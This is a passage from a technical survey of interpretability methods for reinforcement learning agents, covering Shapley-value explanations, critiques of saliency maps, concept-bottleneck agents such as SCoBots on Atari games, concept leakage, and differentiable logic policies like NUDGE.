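| Expected return | 8 / 8 | 0 each | 9 / 4 | +2.5 each |
| Estimated return | 8 / 8.5 | −0.25 each | 9 / 8.5 | +0.25 each |

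To calculate the middle row, the researchers hide the sign only at the junction being examined and let the car drive normally everywhere else. At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect its return, while at the second it affects both. The bottom row reflects the information the sign gives about how far the car still has to go.

The same comparison can help to interpret a stochastic policy. If a car steers left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.3, some feature of the image may be responsible for the preference. If that feature has a large value for the probability but a value near zero for the return, the agent would do about as well without the preference. If both values are large, the preference affects the return.

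Researchers have sometimes treated an explanation of the network's value estimate as an explanation of its behaviour. Beechey and colleagues show why this is a mistake, using the example of a perfect Tic-Tac-Toe player facing a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so the estimated return is always 0 and no square gets any credit, even when the player must block a line immediately to avoid losing. When they explain the actual return instead, the opponent's two squares in that line get the most credit.

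### What does it mean to remove a pixel?

A network needs a value for every pixel, so removing a pixel means replacing its value. A grey square adds new edges and can suggest objects that aren't there. Blurring adds less, but removes only fine detail. Shapley methods usually average over many replacements, commonly chosen in one of two ways.

The conditional approach averages the policy's output over the situations the agent actually visits that match the known features:

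v(C) = E[π(a|S) | S_C = s_C]

The marginal approach keeps the known features and fills in the rest from other situations, whether or not the combination makes sense.

The road-sign car follows the arrow and ignores the distance. The conditional approach still gives each 0.25, because a distance of 10 miles appears only with an arrow to the right, so either one reveals the turn. The marginal approach gives 0.5 to the arrow and 0 to the distance. This describes the car better, but it depends on what the car would do at a sign that points right and says 2 miles, and no such sign exists. In an image, the same procedure could produce half a paddle or two balls, and the network's response to such a picture may be a poor guide to how it plays. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional approach for this reason. They also warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms, which the credit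 their own method gives to the unused distance illustrates.

Neither approach can be applied exactly to raw pixels. With 16 features, there are 65,536 combinations to consider. With the 28,224 inputs of the Atari network, the number of combinations has about 8,500 digits. The conditional approach also needs recorded frames that match the current one on all the known pixels, and there will rarely be any.

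*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains one network to predict action probabilities when some features are hidden, and a second to learn the Shapley values. A variant replaces the first network with a single randomly drawn matching state, which halves the training time. On a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states, the mean squared error was below 0.01. Training also converged on the largest version, which had 36 features and at least 280 billion states, but the researchers could not compute the exact values to check the results. They say high-dimensional continuous states remain a problem because recorded play covers so little of the space.

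### SILVER: from Shapley values to a readable policy

Shapley values explain one decision at a time, and averaging them doesn't give an overview. Over all the states an agent visits, a feature's conditional contributions to the probability of an action average exactly zero, because each one measures a departure from the average. Li, Siddique and Cao took another route in 2025 with SILVER, which uses Shapley values to decide which states a readable policy should learn from. It was limited to tasks with named inputs and two actions, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The extension in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* handles Atari games:

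1. A convolutional network reduces the frames to 16 features.
2. The method computes the 16 Shapley values for states from 1,000 recorded games.
3. It sorts these lists of values into as many clusters as there are actions.
4. For each pair of clusters, it finds a state about equally far from both centres.
5. It asks the trained policy for its action in each of these boundary states.
6. It fits a decision tree or a regression to the boundary states and their actions.

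The original version had no step 5 and inferred the action from the clusters. This can work with two actions, but with many actions a state can be near several clusters at once.

Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of clusters, so the readable policy learns from only 36 examples. One path through a resulting tree leads to action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. The researchers list the features' lack of meaning as one of the method's limitations. The linear regression predicts the number of the action, so an output of 6.37 is read as action 6. Action numbers are only labels, and values between them have no meaning, so it is unsurprising that linear regression generally played worst.

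Agreement with the network was again a poor predictor of how well a policy plays. One logistic regression agreed with its network in 82.9% of Ms. Pac-Man states but still played poorly. A tree for Road Runner agreed with its network in only 54.7% of states but scored higher than the network. That tree may be a good policy, but it explains the network badly because it often chooses different actions.

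Like VIPER, SILVER labels each state with a single action. This loses the most information at the boundary states that SILVER uses, which are meant to be those where the policy is about equally likely to choose either of two actions.

### Testing the stories people tell about the maps

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers were using saliency maps. In a set of 90 papers, 11 used the maps to support claims about an agent's behaviour, with 46 claims in total. All 46 treated a bright region as something the agent was focusing on. Forty also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

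For one of the three, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet next to its usual path. The agent went past without eating it. Other claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver in the game Seaquest but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show that this was false.

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention on an image:

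| Intervention | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Only the pixels | Adding noise that a person can't see |
| Semantics-preserving | The pixels and the game state, but not the concept of interest | Mirroring the Breakout screen |
| Fat-hand | The pixels, the game state and the concept of interest | Moving the player to a new position |

Gradient and blur maps rely on distortions that produce images the game could never show. A claim about tunnels or enemies needs a semantics-preserving test, which changes the game but keeps the tunnel a tunnel. The researchers ran such tests in Toybox, a set of Atari games whose internal state they could edit. They trained agents with a policy-gradient method and made gradient, blur and object maps for each test.

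In Breakout, good players knock a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The agent may have aimed at tunnels in familiar places, but it had not learned a general rule about them. Greydanus and colleagues had seen the tunnel light up on their value map and stay lit until the agent finished it, which suggested that agents learn to recognise a tunnel and aim for it. If so, the bright region should follow the tunnel when the wall moves sideways. In the tests, the region grew fainter when the wall moved left and brighter when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the original pattern, so the brightness depended on where the tunnel was on the screen.

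In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player. Perhaps the agent used the score to keep track of its place in a memorised route. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, by differing amounts, usually because it died earlier, so the score did affect its behaviour. Yet the score's brightness over time stayed nearly the same, even though the agent played quite differently. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was 0.04 to 0.27 for object maps, 0.26 to 0.29 for gradient maps, and slightly negative for blur maps.

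In Amidar, enemies seemed to get brighter on the maps as they approached the player, which would make sense if the agent had learned to avoid them. Across 1,000 frames, object maps showed no consistent relationship between brightness and distance. Blur maps showed a weak one, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, so nearer enemies were somewhat brighter. But when the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13 for blur maps and from −0.06 to 0.04 for object maps.

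Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but cannot explain it on their own. They tested one learning algorithm on two games, so we can't estimate from their results how often explanations based on saliency maps are wrong. But they showed that an explanation can be plausible and consistent with both the map and the agent's behaviour, yet fail a direct test.

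### Where without why

Suppose a saliency map for a driving agent highlights a red car ahead. The agent may be following the car, keeping away from it, or using it to judge its own speed. Blurring the car could change the action scores by the same amount in all three cases, producing the same map. The viewer has to guess the reason and can guess wrong, as happened with a Pong agent whose saliency map misled its readers. Object saliency rules out some of the possibilities by adding a sign that shows whether the car raises or lowers an action's score. But it still only describes what happens when the car disappears, while a driver's rule is mostly about what to do when the car moves.

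Some saliency maps may not show which parts of the image the network uses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, cites earlier experiments on image classifiers in which some saliency methods were insensitive to the network's parameters. A map that doesn't change when the parameters do can't explain what the network learned.

One response is to use better perturbations. Saulières reports a proposal to first work out which kind of perturbation suits the task. In Pong, for example, moving the ball a little would be more natural than smearing it. Researchers working on image classifiers have also developed replacements that keep the image realistic. But according to the breast-scan study, evaluations by perturbation are sensitive to the size of the altered regions, what replaces them, and which output the researchers measure. A claim that a region is important is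 therefore incomplete without a description of how the region was changed.

Another response is to make a map for each action. Suppose blurring a road sign swaps the car's scores for steering right and braking, from 1.3 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 1.3. S is 1.21, so the sign looks very important, but the probability of steering left is still 0.6, so the sign doesn't explain why the car steers left. *Explain Your Move* (Puri et al., 2020) addresses this with two properties, specificity and relevance. A region scores highly if altering it changes the standing of the chosen action, and scores lower if altering it mainly changes the scores of the other actions. This is an improvement for stochastic policies, where every action with a substantial probability may need its own map, but each map still shows only a location.

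The most convincing defence of saliency maps is the modest claim that they can suggest hypotheses. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each hypothesis in a fixed form: a set of objects is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. Each part can then be tested. Greydanus and colleagues provide a good example of this use. Their Ms. Pac-Man agents were weak, and the maps suggested that the agents weren't tracking the ghosts. The researchers then looked at the reward function, which they could check without the maps, and found that an agent received a reward of zero when a ghost caught it.

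Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn this advice into a procedure. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object to get one number per object, such as the ball or the paddle. Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, distributes the network's output backwards through the layers while keeping the total constant. They use the same labelled frames throughout training, so any change in the numbers comes from the network, not the images. They then compare agents that differ in one respect, check whether the agents also behave differently, and repeat key results with gradient and blur methods.

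They applied the procedure to four learning algorithms on Atari games, to Pong with altered rewards, and to a simulated human body that receives both vision and information about its own posture. It revealed differences between the algorithms, unintended strategies that the rewards had encouraged, and agents that relied too heavily on redundant senses. These patterns corresponded to measurable differences in behaviour. This answers much of the complaint that such evidence is anecdotal, but somebody has to label the objects first, and a number for the ball doesn't explain how the agent uses it.

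All these tests are limited because nobody knows the correct map for a trained network. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) builds on a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor. The methods found structure that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip worked. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console, which uses a version of the same chip, so that gradients can flow through it. Their versions match the reference emulator exactly on all 64 supported games. Researchers can now compute a gradient map for, say, the path from the joystick to the screen and compare it with the known wiring.

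So far the team has only shown that such comparisons are possible. The test also relies on the known mechanism of the console rather than that of an agent playing on it, so a saliency method could pass and still fail on a trained network. Still, a method that fails on the console, where every step is known, would be hard to trust on an agent.

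## Can images be turned into objects and concepts before the agent decides?

A saliency map leaves the network unchanged. Another approach rebuilds the agent so that it first converts the image into named quantities and then chooses its action from those alone. If the conversion works, the decision trees and programs that need symbolic input can also play from pixels.

Researchers call such a layer of named quantities a concept bottleneck, because all information has to pass through it. Koh and colleagues studied the idea systematically in 2020 for image classifiers. One network, g, predicts concepts from the image, c = g(x), and a second, f, predicts the label from the concepts alone, y = f(c). For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might be wing colour and beak shape. A person can correct a wrong concept, which researchers call an intervention, and see how the prediction changes.

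In most games, an agent needs to know how objects relate to each other as well as the properties of each one. In Pong, for example, the ball's height matters mainly relative to the paddle's. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), which have one bottleneck for objects followed by another for the relations between them.

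### From a frame to an action

A SCoBot chooses an action in three stages:

1. The object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects. Each object has a class, such as "ball", and properties such as its current and previous position, size, colour and orientation.
2. The relation extractor applies a list of functions to the objects, such as the distance between two objects along each axis, or an object's speed and velocity.
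3. The action selector picks an action from the resulting numbers.

Suppose the ball in Pong is at (80, 100), was at (76, 98) one step earlier, and the agent's paddle is at (140, 112), with vertical positions measured from the top of the screen. The relation extractor computes that the ball has a velocity of (4, 2) and a speed of about 4.5, and that it is 12 pixels above the paddle. A decision tree can then move the paddle up if the ball is more than 5 pixels above it, a rule that anyone who has seen the game can follow.

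Only the action selector learns from the reward. The relation functions are written by hand and stay fixed. The object extractor could be a pretrained network, but in the main experiments it was a program that needed no training. The action selector starts as a small network with two layers of 64 units. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy, trains it for 20 million frames. VIPER then distils the network into a decision tree.

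PPO trains a stochastic policy, here with an entropy bonus, but the researchers used deterministic actions in all their tests. VIPER's trees are also deterministic. The experiments therefore don't show whether the randomness was useful.

Because the concepts have names, people can edit them. In the "guided" SCoBots, the researchers removed concepts they considered irrelevant, such as colours in Pong. In some games they also added a reward computed from the concepts,

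R = Σ α_g · g

where g is the value of a concept and α_g is a weight that a person chooses.

### Results on nine Atari games

| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Pixel network | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
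| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

SCoBots matched or beat the pixel network in most games. The clearest exception is Boxing, where guidance made the agent worse. The researchers had removed the boxers' previous positions from the guided version, so it couldn't tell how they were moving, which may be the reason.

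The pixel network was also a fairly weak baseline. The same kind of network scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix when the researchers used an older version of the games and clipped rewards, as is standard. They report no SCoBot scores for that set-up, so the claim that SCoBots are competitive applies only to the newer one.

The extra rewards account for some of the largest gains. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tend to stay there. Agents rewarded for moving towards the joey completed the level. Named concepts make a reward easy to write down, but it can still encourage the wrong behaviour. In Skiing, the agent was first rewarded for its position relative to the two flags of a gate, and it learned to stop between them, so the researchers had to add a reward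 for speed.

The researchers also removed the relations between objects and gave the action selector only each object's own properties. The trees got worse in six of the nine games, but the neural version got significantly worse only in Seaquest. A network can compute a missing distance by subtracting one position from another, whereas a tree needs many splits to approximate the subtraction. The readable tree policies therefore depend on someone supplying the right relations.

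Even networks seem to benefit from relations more than this test suggests. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 13 Atari games and rescaled the scores so that a random player gets 0 and a human 1. A transformer, a network that can process lists of objects, scored 0.54 with positions measured from the corner of the screen and 1.10 with positions measured from the player. A pixel network scored 0.69. When the researchers shifted the whole scene, the transformer lost 50% of its performance with screen positions and about 1% with relative positions. A network can learn to calculate relative positions from screen positions, but apparently mainly for the places it has visited. These transformers aren't readable policies, and the researchers chose the reference object by hand. In a game of tag, measuring positions from an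 irrelevant moving object reduced the number of catches from 22.4 to 0.7.

### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

The unguided Pong agent scored 17.2 out of a possible 21 while largely ignoring the ball. The score did not reveal this problem, but Delfosse and colleagues found it by following a decision through the agent's tree. The decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles.

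The program that controls the opponent makes its paddle follow the ball with a small delay. The researchers let an agent play randomly for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%. An agent that copies the opponent's height will therefore usually be in the right place to return the ball. They also point out that the ball flickers on the screen, which would make the paddle a more reliable guide. That could explain the behaviour of a pixel network, but less obviously that of SCoBots, which didn't get object positions from the screen.

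The researchers then tested the trained agents in two altered versions of Pong, one where the opponent was invisible but still played, and one where it stopped moving after returning the ball. With the opponent hidden, SCoBots and pixel networks both fell to about the level of random play. Pixel networks trained by deep Q-learning dropped similarly, so the problem wasn't specific to SCoBots or to PPO.

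Saliency maps of the pixel networks had highlighted the player's paddle, the ball and the opponent, as one would expect from an agent that tracks the ball and tries to hit it past the opponent. The networks may have been sensitive to all three objects, but the maps couldn't show that an agent needed the opponent in order to return the ball.

An agent that collapses when an object is hidden may do so only because it has never seen the game without that object. Stopping the opponent from moving is a cleaner test, because everything stays visible and only the correlation breaks. Further evidence came when the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which could play both normal Pong and the version with the hidden opponent. These agents learned to win with steep shots that were hard for the opponent to catch.

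In normal Pong, the repaired agents scored 17.5, almost the same as before. No amount of testing in the original game would have distinguished the two strategies, but one path through the tree was enough to make a reader suspect that the agent was following the opponent. A person still had to decide that this was a mistake, because it worked in the game the agent trained on.

### Who finds the objects?

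All the SCoBots in these experiments got their objects from OCAtari, a tool that reads them from the game's memory, while the pixel networks had to locate the ball in the image. The comparison between them therefore mixes the effect of a readable policy with the effect of much better input. It shows that a tree can play well when it has accurate objects, which Bastani and colleagues had already found in Pong, but not that a tree can play well from pixels.

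To imitate a real detector, Delfosse and colleagues hid objects with a probability of 5% and added random errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels to each coordinate. Agents that learned with this noise did about as well as without it in every game except Kangaroo. This is encouraging, but the test used the neural agents, not the trees. A tree may be more fragile, because a small error can push a value across a threshold and change the action. Real detectors also tend to repeat the same errors, such as missing a particular small object or confusing two particular shapes, rather than fail at random.

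One way to find objects without labels is to look for things that move together. Goel, Weng and Poupart (2018), in *Unsupervised Video Object Segmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to predict 20 masks for each pair of frames and a movement for each mask. The predicted movement of pixel (i, j) is

F_ij = Σ M_ij⁽ᵏ⁾ t_k + c

where M_ij⁽ᵏ⁾ says how strongly the pixel belongs to object k, t_k is that object's movement and c is the movement of the camera. The network uses these movements to reconstruct one frame from the other, and the error in the reconstruction trains it. In Breakout, it split the paddle into a left and a right part and ignored the middle. Moving a plain-coloured bar changes the pixels only at its ends, so this was a good solution to the training problem, but it isn't what a person means by a paddle. The masks also didn't form a bottleneck, since the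 policy received further information from a second network that processed the raw frames.

*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) introduced the first SCoBots that worked from pixels throughout. Their extractor learned to reconstruct each image from a background and a set of objects, and it also used motion as a training signal. A clustering algorithm then sorted the objects into classes, and a tracker matched them from one frame to the next. PPO trained a network on the resulting relations, and another algorithm turned the network into a set of if-then rules that vote on the action.

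| Action selector | Source of the objects | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Game memory | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Network | Learned extractor | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules | Game memory | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules | Learned extractor | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Pixel network | None | 16.4 | 90.3 |

When objects are extracted from pixels instead of read from memory, the agent still plays Pong nearly as well, but not Boxing. For the rules with learned objects, the table shows only the best of four configurations. In Pong, the other three scored between −7.6 and −3.2, even though one of them came from a network that had scored 16.8. In Skiing, the extractor identified only about four out of five objects and mistook many trees for the player. The researchers didn't train an agent on that game, because its reward comes so late that even pixel networks struggle to learn it.

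The one system that went all the way from pixels to rules lost some performance at the first stage, and its final rules were hard to read. There were many of them, with long lists of conditions, and rules that recommended different actions could apply to the same situation.

General-purpose vision models have since made object extraction easier. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (2024) used two of them, FastSAM and DeAot, to outline the objects in Atari frames, and the outlines were accurate in most cases. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) combined ready-made object detectors with concept bottlenecks and used ordinary photographs, whereas earlier object-based bottlenecks had used synthetic images. But its task was classification, so an error affected only one label and couldn't lead an agent into unfamiliar situations.

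By 2026, a robot could find an object by giving a vision model its name. *EMERGE-Policy* (2026) does this with SAM3 and reports that the model sometimes fails to detect objects when something blocks the view, the light changes, or the description is ambiguous, as with a "brown barbecue sauce bottle". The system compensates by adding information about the scene's 3D geometry.

Much of the research on policies still avoids the problem of turning images into objects. Derstroff and colleagues read their Atari objects from the game's memory and state that they "assume a perfect object extractor". Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, used objects found by a vision-language model but considered them too noisy for the policy to depend on. Their policy instead learns to reconstruct the objects as a side task and gets an exploration reward based on how well it does so. A real robot arm trained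 this way succeeded in 80% of attempts, but because the policy can act without relying on the objects, reading them doesn't tell anyone why the arm moved.

### How accurate do the concepts have to be?

A concept bottleneck can fail even if every concept is correct. Suppose a driving policy's only input is the concept "obstacle ahead". It then receives the same input for obstacles on the left and on the right, although they call for different actions. The bottleneck has created state aliasing that the camera image did not have.

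Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, use this observation to choose concepts automatically. They compare pairs of states with the same concept values, and define ε as the largest difference in the expected return of any action between two such states. The loss from using the concepts is then at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 200. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The idea behind it is still a sensible way to compare sets of concepts. The algorithm picked a quarter of the available concepts in each of five tasks and beat the best simple alternative in four, by 5% to 159%. Pong was the exception when the concepts were perfectly accurate.

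When networks predicted the concepts from images, the accuracy a policy needed varied greatly between tasks. In a small grid world, predictors that were 95% accurate were enough for a score of 93 out of 100. They weren't enough in Pong because of the number of concepts. The researchers had divided positions and speeds into 228 yes-or-no questions and used 57 of them. If each answer is 95% accurate, about three are wrong in each frame on average.

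Robot images are harder still. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) trained a bottleneck to recognise objects such as bowls and cups, and states such as "grasped", in a large set of manipulation tasks. Its average accuracy was 91.9%. If a decision depended on ten such concepts and their errors were independent, all ten would be right only 43% of the time.

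Somebody also has to label the images that the predictors learn from. *LICORICE* (2024) tries to train agents from pixels with as few labels as possible. In three of its five environments, the researchers could take perfect labels from the simulation's source code, but that isn't possible for a robot in a real kitchen.

### When a concept's value carries more than its name

Concept leakage occurs when a concept's value contains information that the concept's name doesn't cover. Suppose the car's concept "obstacle ahead" has a value between 0 and 1. During training, the network might learn to output 0.91 when the obstacle is slightly to the left and 0.97 when it is slightly to the right. A reader would take both values to mean "yes", but the policy can use the difference to decide where to steer.

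*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition. A concept leaks information about the task if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true value of the concept, Ĉ is the predicted value, and Y is the correct answer. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Researchers have several ways to test for leakage:

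- **Surplus accuracy.** *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares the model with the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. If the true concepts allow 80% accuracy and the model reaches 86%, the extra 6 points are leakage.
- **Shuffled labels.** *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains models on concept labels that belong to other images. A model that relies on what the concepts mean should then do no better than chance. One popular type of bottleneck still did much better, because its final layer could read the answer from continuous concept values.
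- **True values.** In an experiment with several cooperating agents, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) replaced every predicted concept with its true value at every step. Rewards fell slightly, which suggests a small amount of leakage.

Leakage can make a correction harmful. If somebody changes the car's 0.91 to a 1 because there is an obstacle, they erase the information about which side the obstacle is on, and the car may steer worse.

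For a stochastic policy, leakage can also look like randomness. Suppose the car always steers right when its value for "obstacle ahead" is 0.91 and left when the value is 0.97. A person who sees only "obstacle ahead: yes" would see the car go sometimes left and sometimes right, and might conclude that it chooses at random, even though the exact value determines every choice. To attribute the variation to randomness, one would first have to hold the exact concept values fixed, not just their labels.

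Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 removes most of the room for hidden information, but also loses some useful detail. Training the concepts separately from the task helps too. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) cites evidence that training them together causes significant leakage, even when the concepts are uncorrelated. In a SCoBot, the reward never changes the object extractor, so training on the reward can't add hidden information to the ball's coordinates. The Pong agent relied on its opponent's height because it happened to be a good substitute for the ball's, not because it contained hidden information.

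Some designs deliberately let information bypass the concepts, usually to improve performance. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that some leakage is benign. That may be true if the goal is an accurate model whose concepts people can still correct. The claim is harder to accept if the goal is to know why an agent acted, because a reader can't tell how much of the decision went through the named concepts.

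When a concept keeps its meaning, changing it can show how it affects the whole distribution of actions. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), forcing a concept called "Range" to 1 sharply raised the probability that an agent in a team game of tag would try to tag an opponent. Stochastic policies need this kind of explanation, which accounts for the probability of an action rather than a single sampled action.

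### Named in advance or found afterwards

Labels and hand-written relations are expensive, and people may leave out a concept that the agent needs. An alternative is to train an ordinary agent first and look for concepts in what it has learned. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, does this in three steps:

1. Train an agent and freeze the part of its network that turns observations into a list of features.
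2. Record the features during play and sort them into 64 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points around a centre.
3. Train a new policy that receives only the number of the nearest cluster.

The main experiments use Go on a small 7 × 7 board. The input is a 7 × 7 × 3 grid that records whether each point holds a black stone, a white stone or nothing. The method therefore starts from symbolic input and doesn't have to find the stones in an image.

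An agent trained with PPO won 98.5% of its games against the program GnuGo, and the version with 64 clusters won 99.1%. Replacing a state's cluster with another changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials, which Pravetz presents as evidence that the clusters cause the agent's decisions. But the clustered version's policy receives only the cluster number, so the clusters were almost certain to affect its moves. The percentage mostly measures how often two clusters lead to different moves.

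A more informative test replaced the moves for one cluster with random legal ones. Cluster 47 was the most common, covering 33% of states, and randomizing its moves reduced the win rate from 100% to 90.6%. Randomizing the moves for cluster 16 had a larger effect, reducing the win rate to 51.8%, even though that cluster covered only 15.4% of states.

The win rates are weak evidence that the clusters capture strategy. In a second agent, which had learned by imitating GnuGo, the network put every position into the same cluster during play. Its policy therefore couldn't respond to the board, yet the agent won 98% of its games. GnuGo evidently has a weakness on small boards that a fixed strategy can exploit.

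The clusters also depend on the algorithm's random starting point. Agreement between groupings from different starting points was 0.214, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. By a more lenient measure, it was 0.587. Someone who worked out what cluster 16 meant might find no exact equivalent after running the algorithm again.

On Breakout, where the input was game frames, a PPO agent that earned 15.1 points per life earned only 0.3 when it had to use clusters, the same as a random player. Pravetz's explanation is that frames with similar features can require opposite moves depending on where the ball is heading, and the cluster number doesn't preserve this. This is state aliasing again, and it was so severe that the policy learned little more than how often each action occurs overall.

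Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, try to tie discovered concepts more closely to what agents observe. Their agents learn a small set of concepts while learning to cooperate, and a second network has to reconstruct each agent's observation from its concepts. This discourages concepts unrelated to the observation and lets the researchers check which observed features each concept relates to. But a concept can contain everything needed to reconstruct the observation and still mix several ideas that people would keep apart. To name a concept, somebody has to look at the situations in which it is active and work out what, if anything, they have in common.

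## Can an agent follow readable rules whose terms it has learned from images?

A decision tree compares numbers with thresholds, so it needs a fixed list of numbers as input. Logic rules can refer to objects and the relations between them, so a condition such as "a shark is close to the submarine" makes sense whether the screen shows ten sharks or none. But ordinary logic has only true and false, while policy-gradient training needs quantities that can change gradually. Differentiable logic solves this by giving every fact a value between 0 and 1. The rules still need a definition of "close to" in terms of positions on the screen, and it remains open whether an agent can learn one.

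### From a ladder's position to a probability

Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, trained an agent whose rules for the Atari game Kangaroo include the following, each with a learned weight:

- 0.74: go right if the player is left of a ladder and on the same floor.
- 0.72: go left if the player is right of a ladder and on the same floor.
- 0.73: go up if the player is on a ladder and on the same floor.

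An earlier method called NUDGE, which Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, shows how rules like these can produce action probabilities. In simplified form, and with invented truth values, the steps are:

1. An object detector, or a tool that reads the game's memory, supplies the positions of the objects. Suppose the ladder is 20 pixels to the right of the player.
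2. A valuation function turns positions into a soft truth value for each fact. If "left of" is 1/(1 + e^(−d/10)), where d is the distance to the right in pixels, its value is 0.88. Say that "right of" is 0.12, "on a ladder" is 0.05 and "same floor" is 0.95.
3. The reasoner multiplies the truth values of a rule's conditions by the rule's weight. The score for going right is 0.74 × 0.88 × 0.95 = 0.62. Going left gets 0.08 and going up gets 0.03.
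4. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities of 0.47 for right, 0.27 for left and 0.26 for up.

If several rules recommend the same action, NUDGE combines their scores with a smooth version of the maximum. Every step is differentiable, so training can adjust the weights as REINFORCE adjusts a network's parameters, with a separate neural network supplying the baseline.

The policy is stochastic by construction, because a softmax never gives any action a probability of zero. The scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, so the softmax also can't strongly favor one action. If going right scored 1 and the other two actions scored 0, the probability of going right would be e/(e + 2), or 58%. With the 18 actions of a full Atari controller, it would be 14%. An implementation could rescale the scores before the softmax to make the best action more likely. Without rescaling, the kangaroo in the example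 walks away from the ladder about a quarter of the time because of the formula, not because of uncertainty about the ladder or any benefit from acting randomly.

### What does a rule's weight tell a reader?

In the example, the probability of going right was 0.47, although the weight was 0.74. Halving the weight would lower the probability only to 0.39. The three weights are nearly equal, so the choice between these rules depends mostly on which conditions hold.

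A reader can't interpret a rule's weight without the valuation functions, because a rule with weight 0.8 and a condition that is 0.5 true gets the same score as a rule with weight 0.5 and a condition that is 0.8 true. In NUDGE, the weights come from a softmax over candidate rules, so a rule's weight also depends on the other candidates.

Yet someone who read only the text of the rules could badly misjudge how the agent plays, because its play also depends heavily on the rules' weights. Delfosse and colleagues took trained NUDGE agents and set every weight to 1 while keeping the rules. In Loot, a game of matching keys to chests, these agents scored 0.51, about the same as random play (0.57). With the learned weights, they scored 5.66.

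NUDGE also computes which facts mattered for a particular action, using the gradient of the action's score with respect to each fact's truth value. In GetOut, the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door. In one state where it went right, the largest gradients belonged to "the agent does not have the key" and "the key is to the right of the agent". For a neural agent in the same state, the key's horizontal position and velocity ranked highest. The researchers treat the neural explanation as worse because the key's velocity is irrelevant, but the explanation may still be accurate, since the network may have relied on velocity anyway. The comparison does show that the logic agent could base its choice only on sensible facts.

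### Where do the rules come from?

Jiang and Luo began this line of work with *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their method generates every rule that fits a set of templates, gives each rule a weight and trains the weights with policy gradients. The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations, so the method only worked in small abstract environments. It can also invent new predicates (the terms that stand for properties and relations) without giving them a meaning, which makes the resulting rules hard to read. *Differentiable Logic Machines* (Zimmer, Feng and colleagues, 2021) made training scale better by putting the weights on predicates instead of whole rules.

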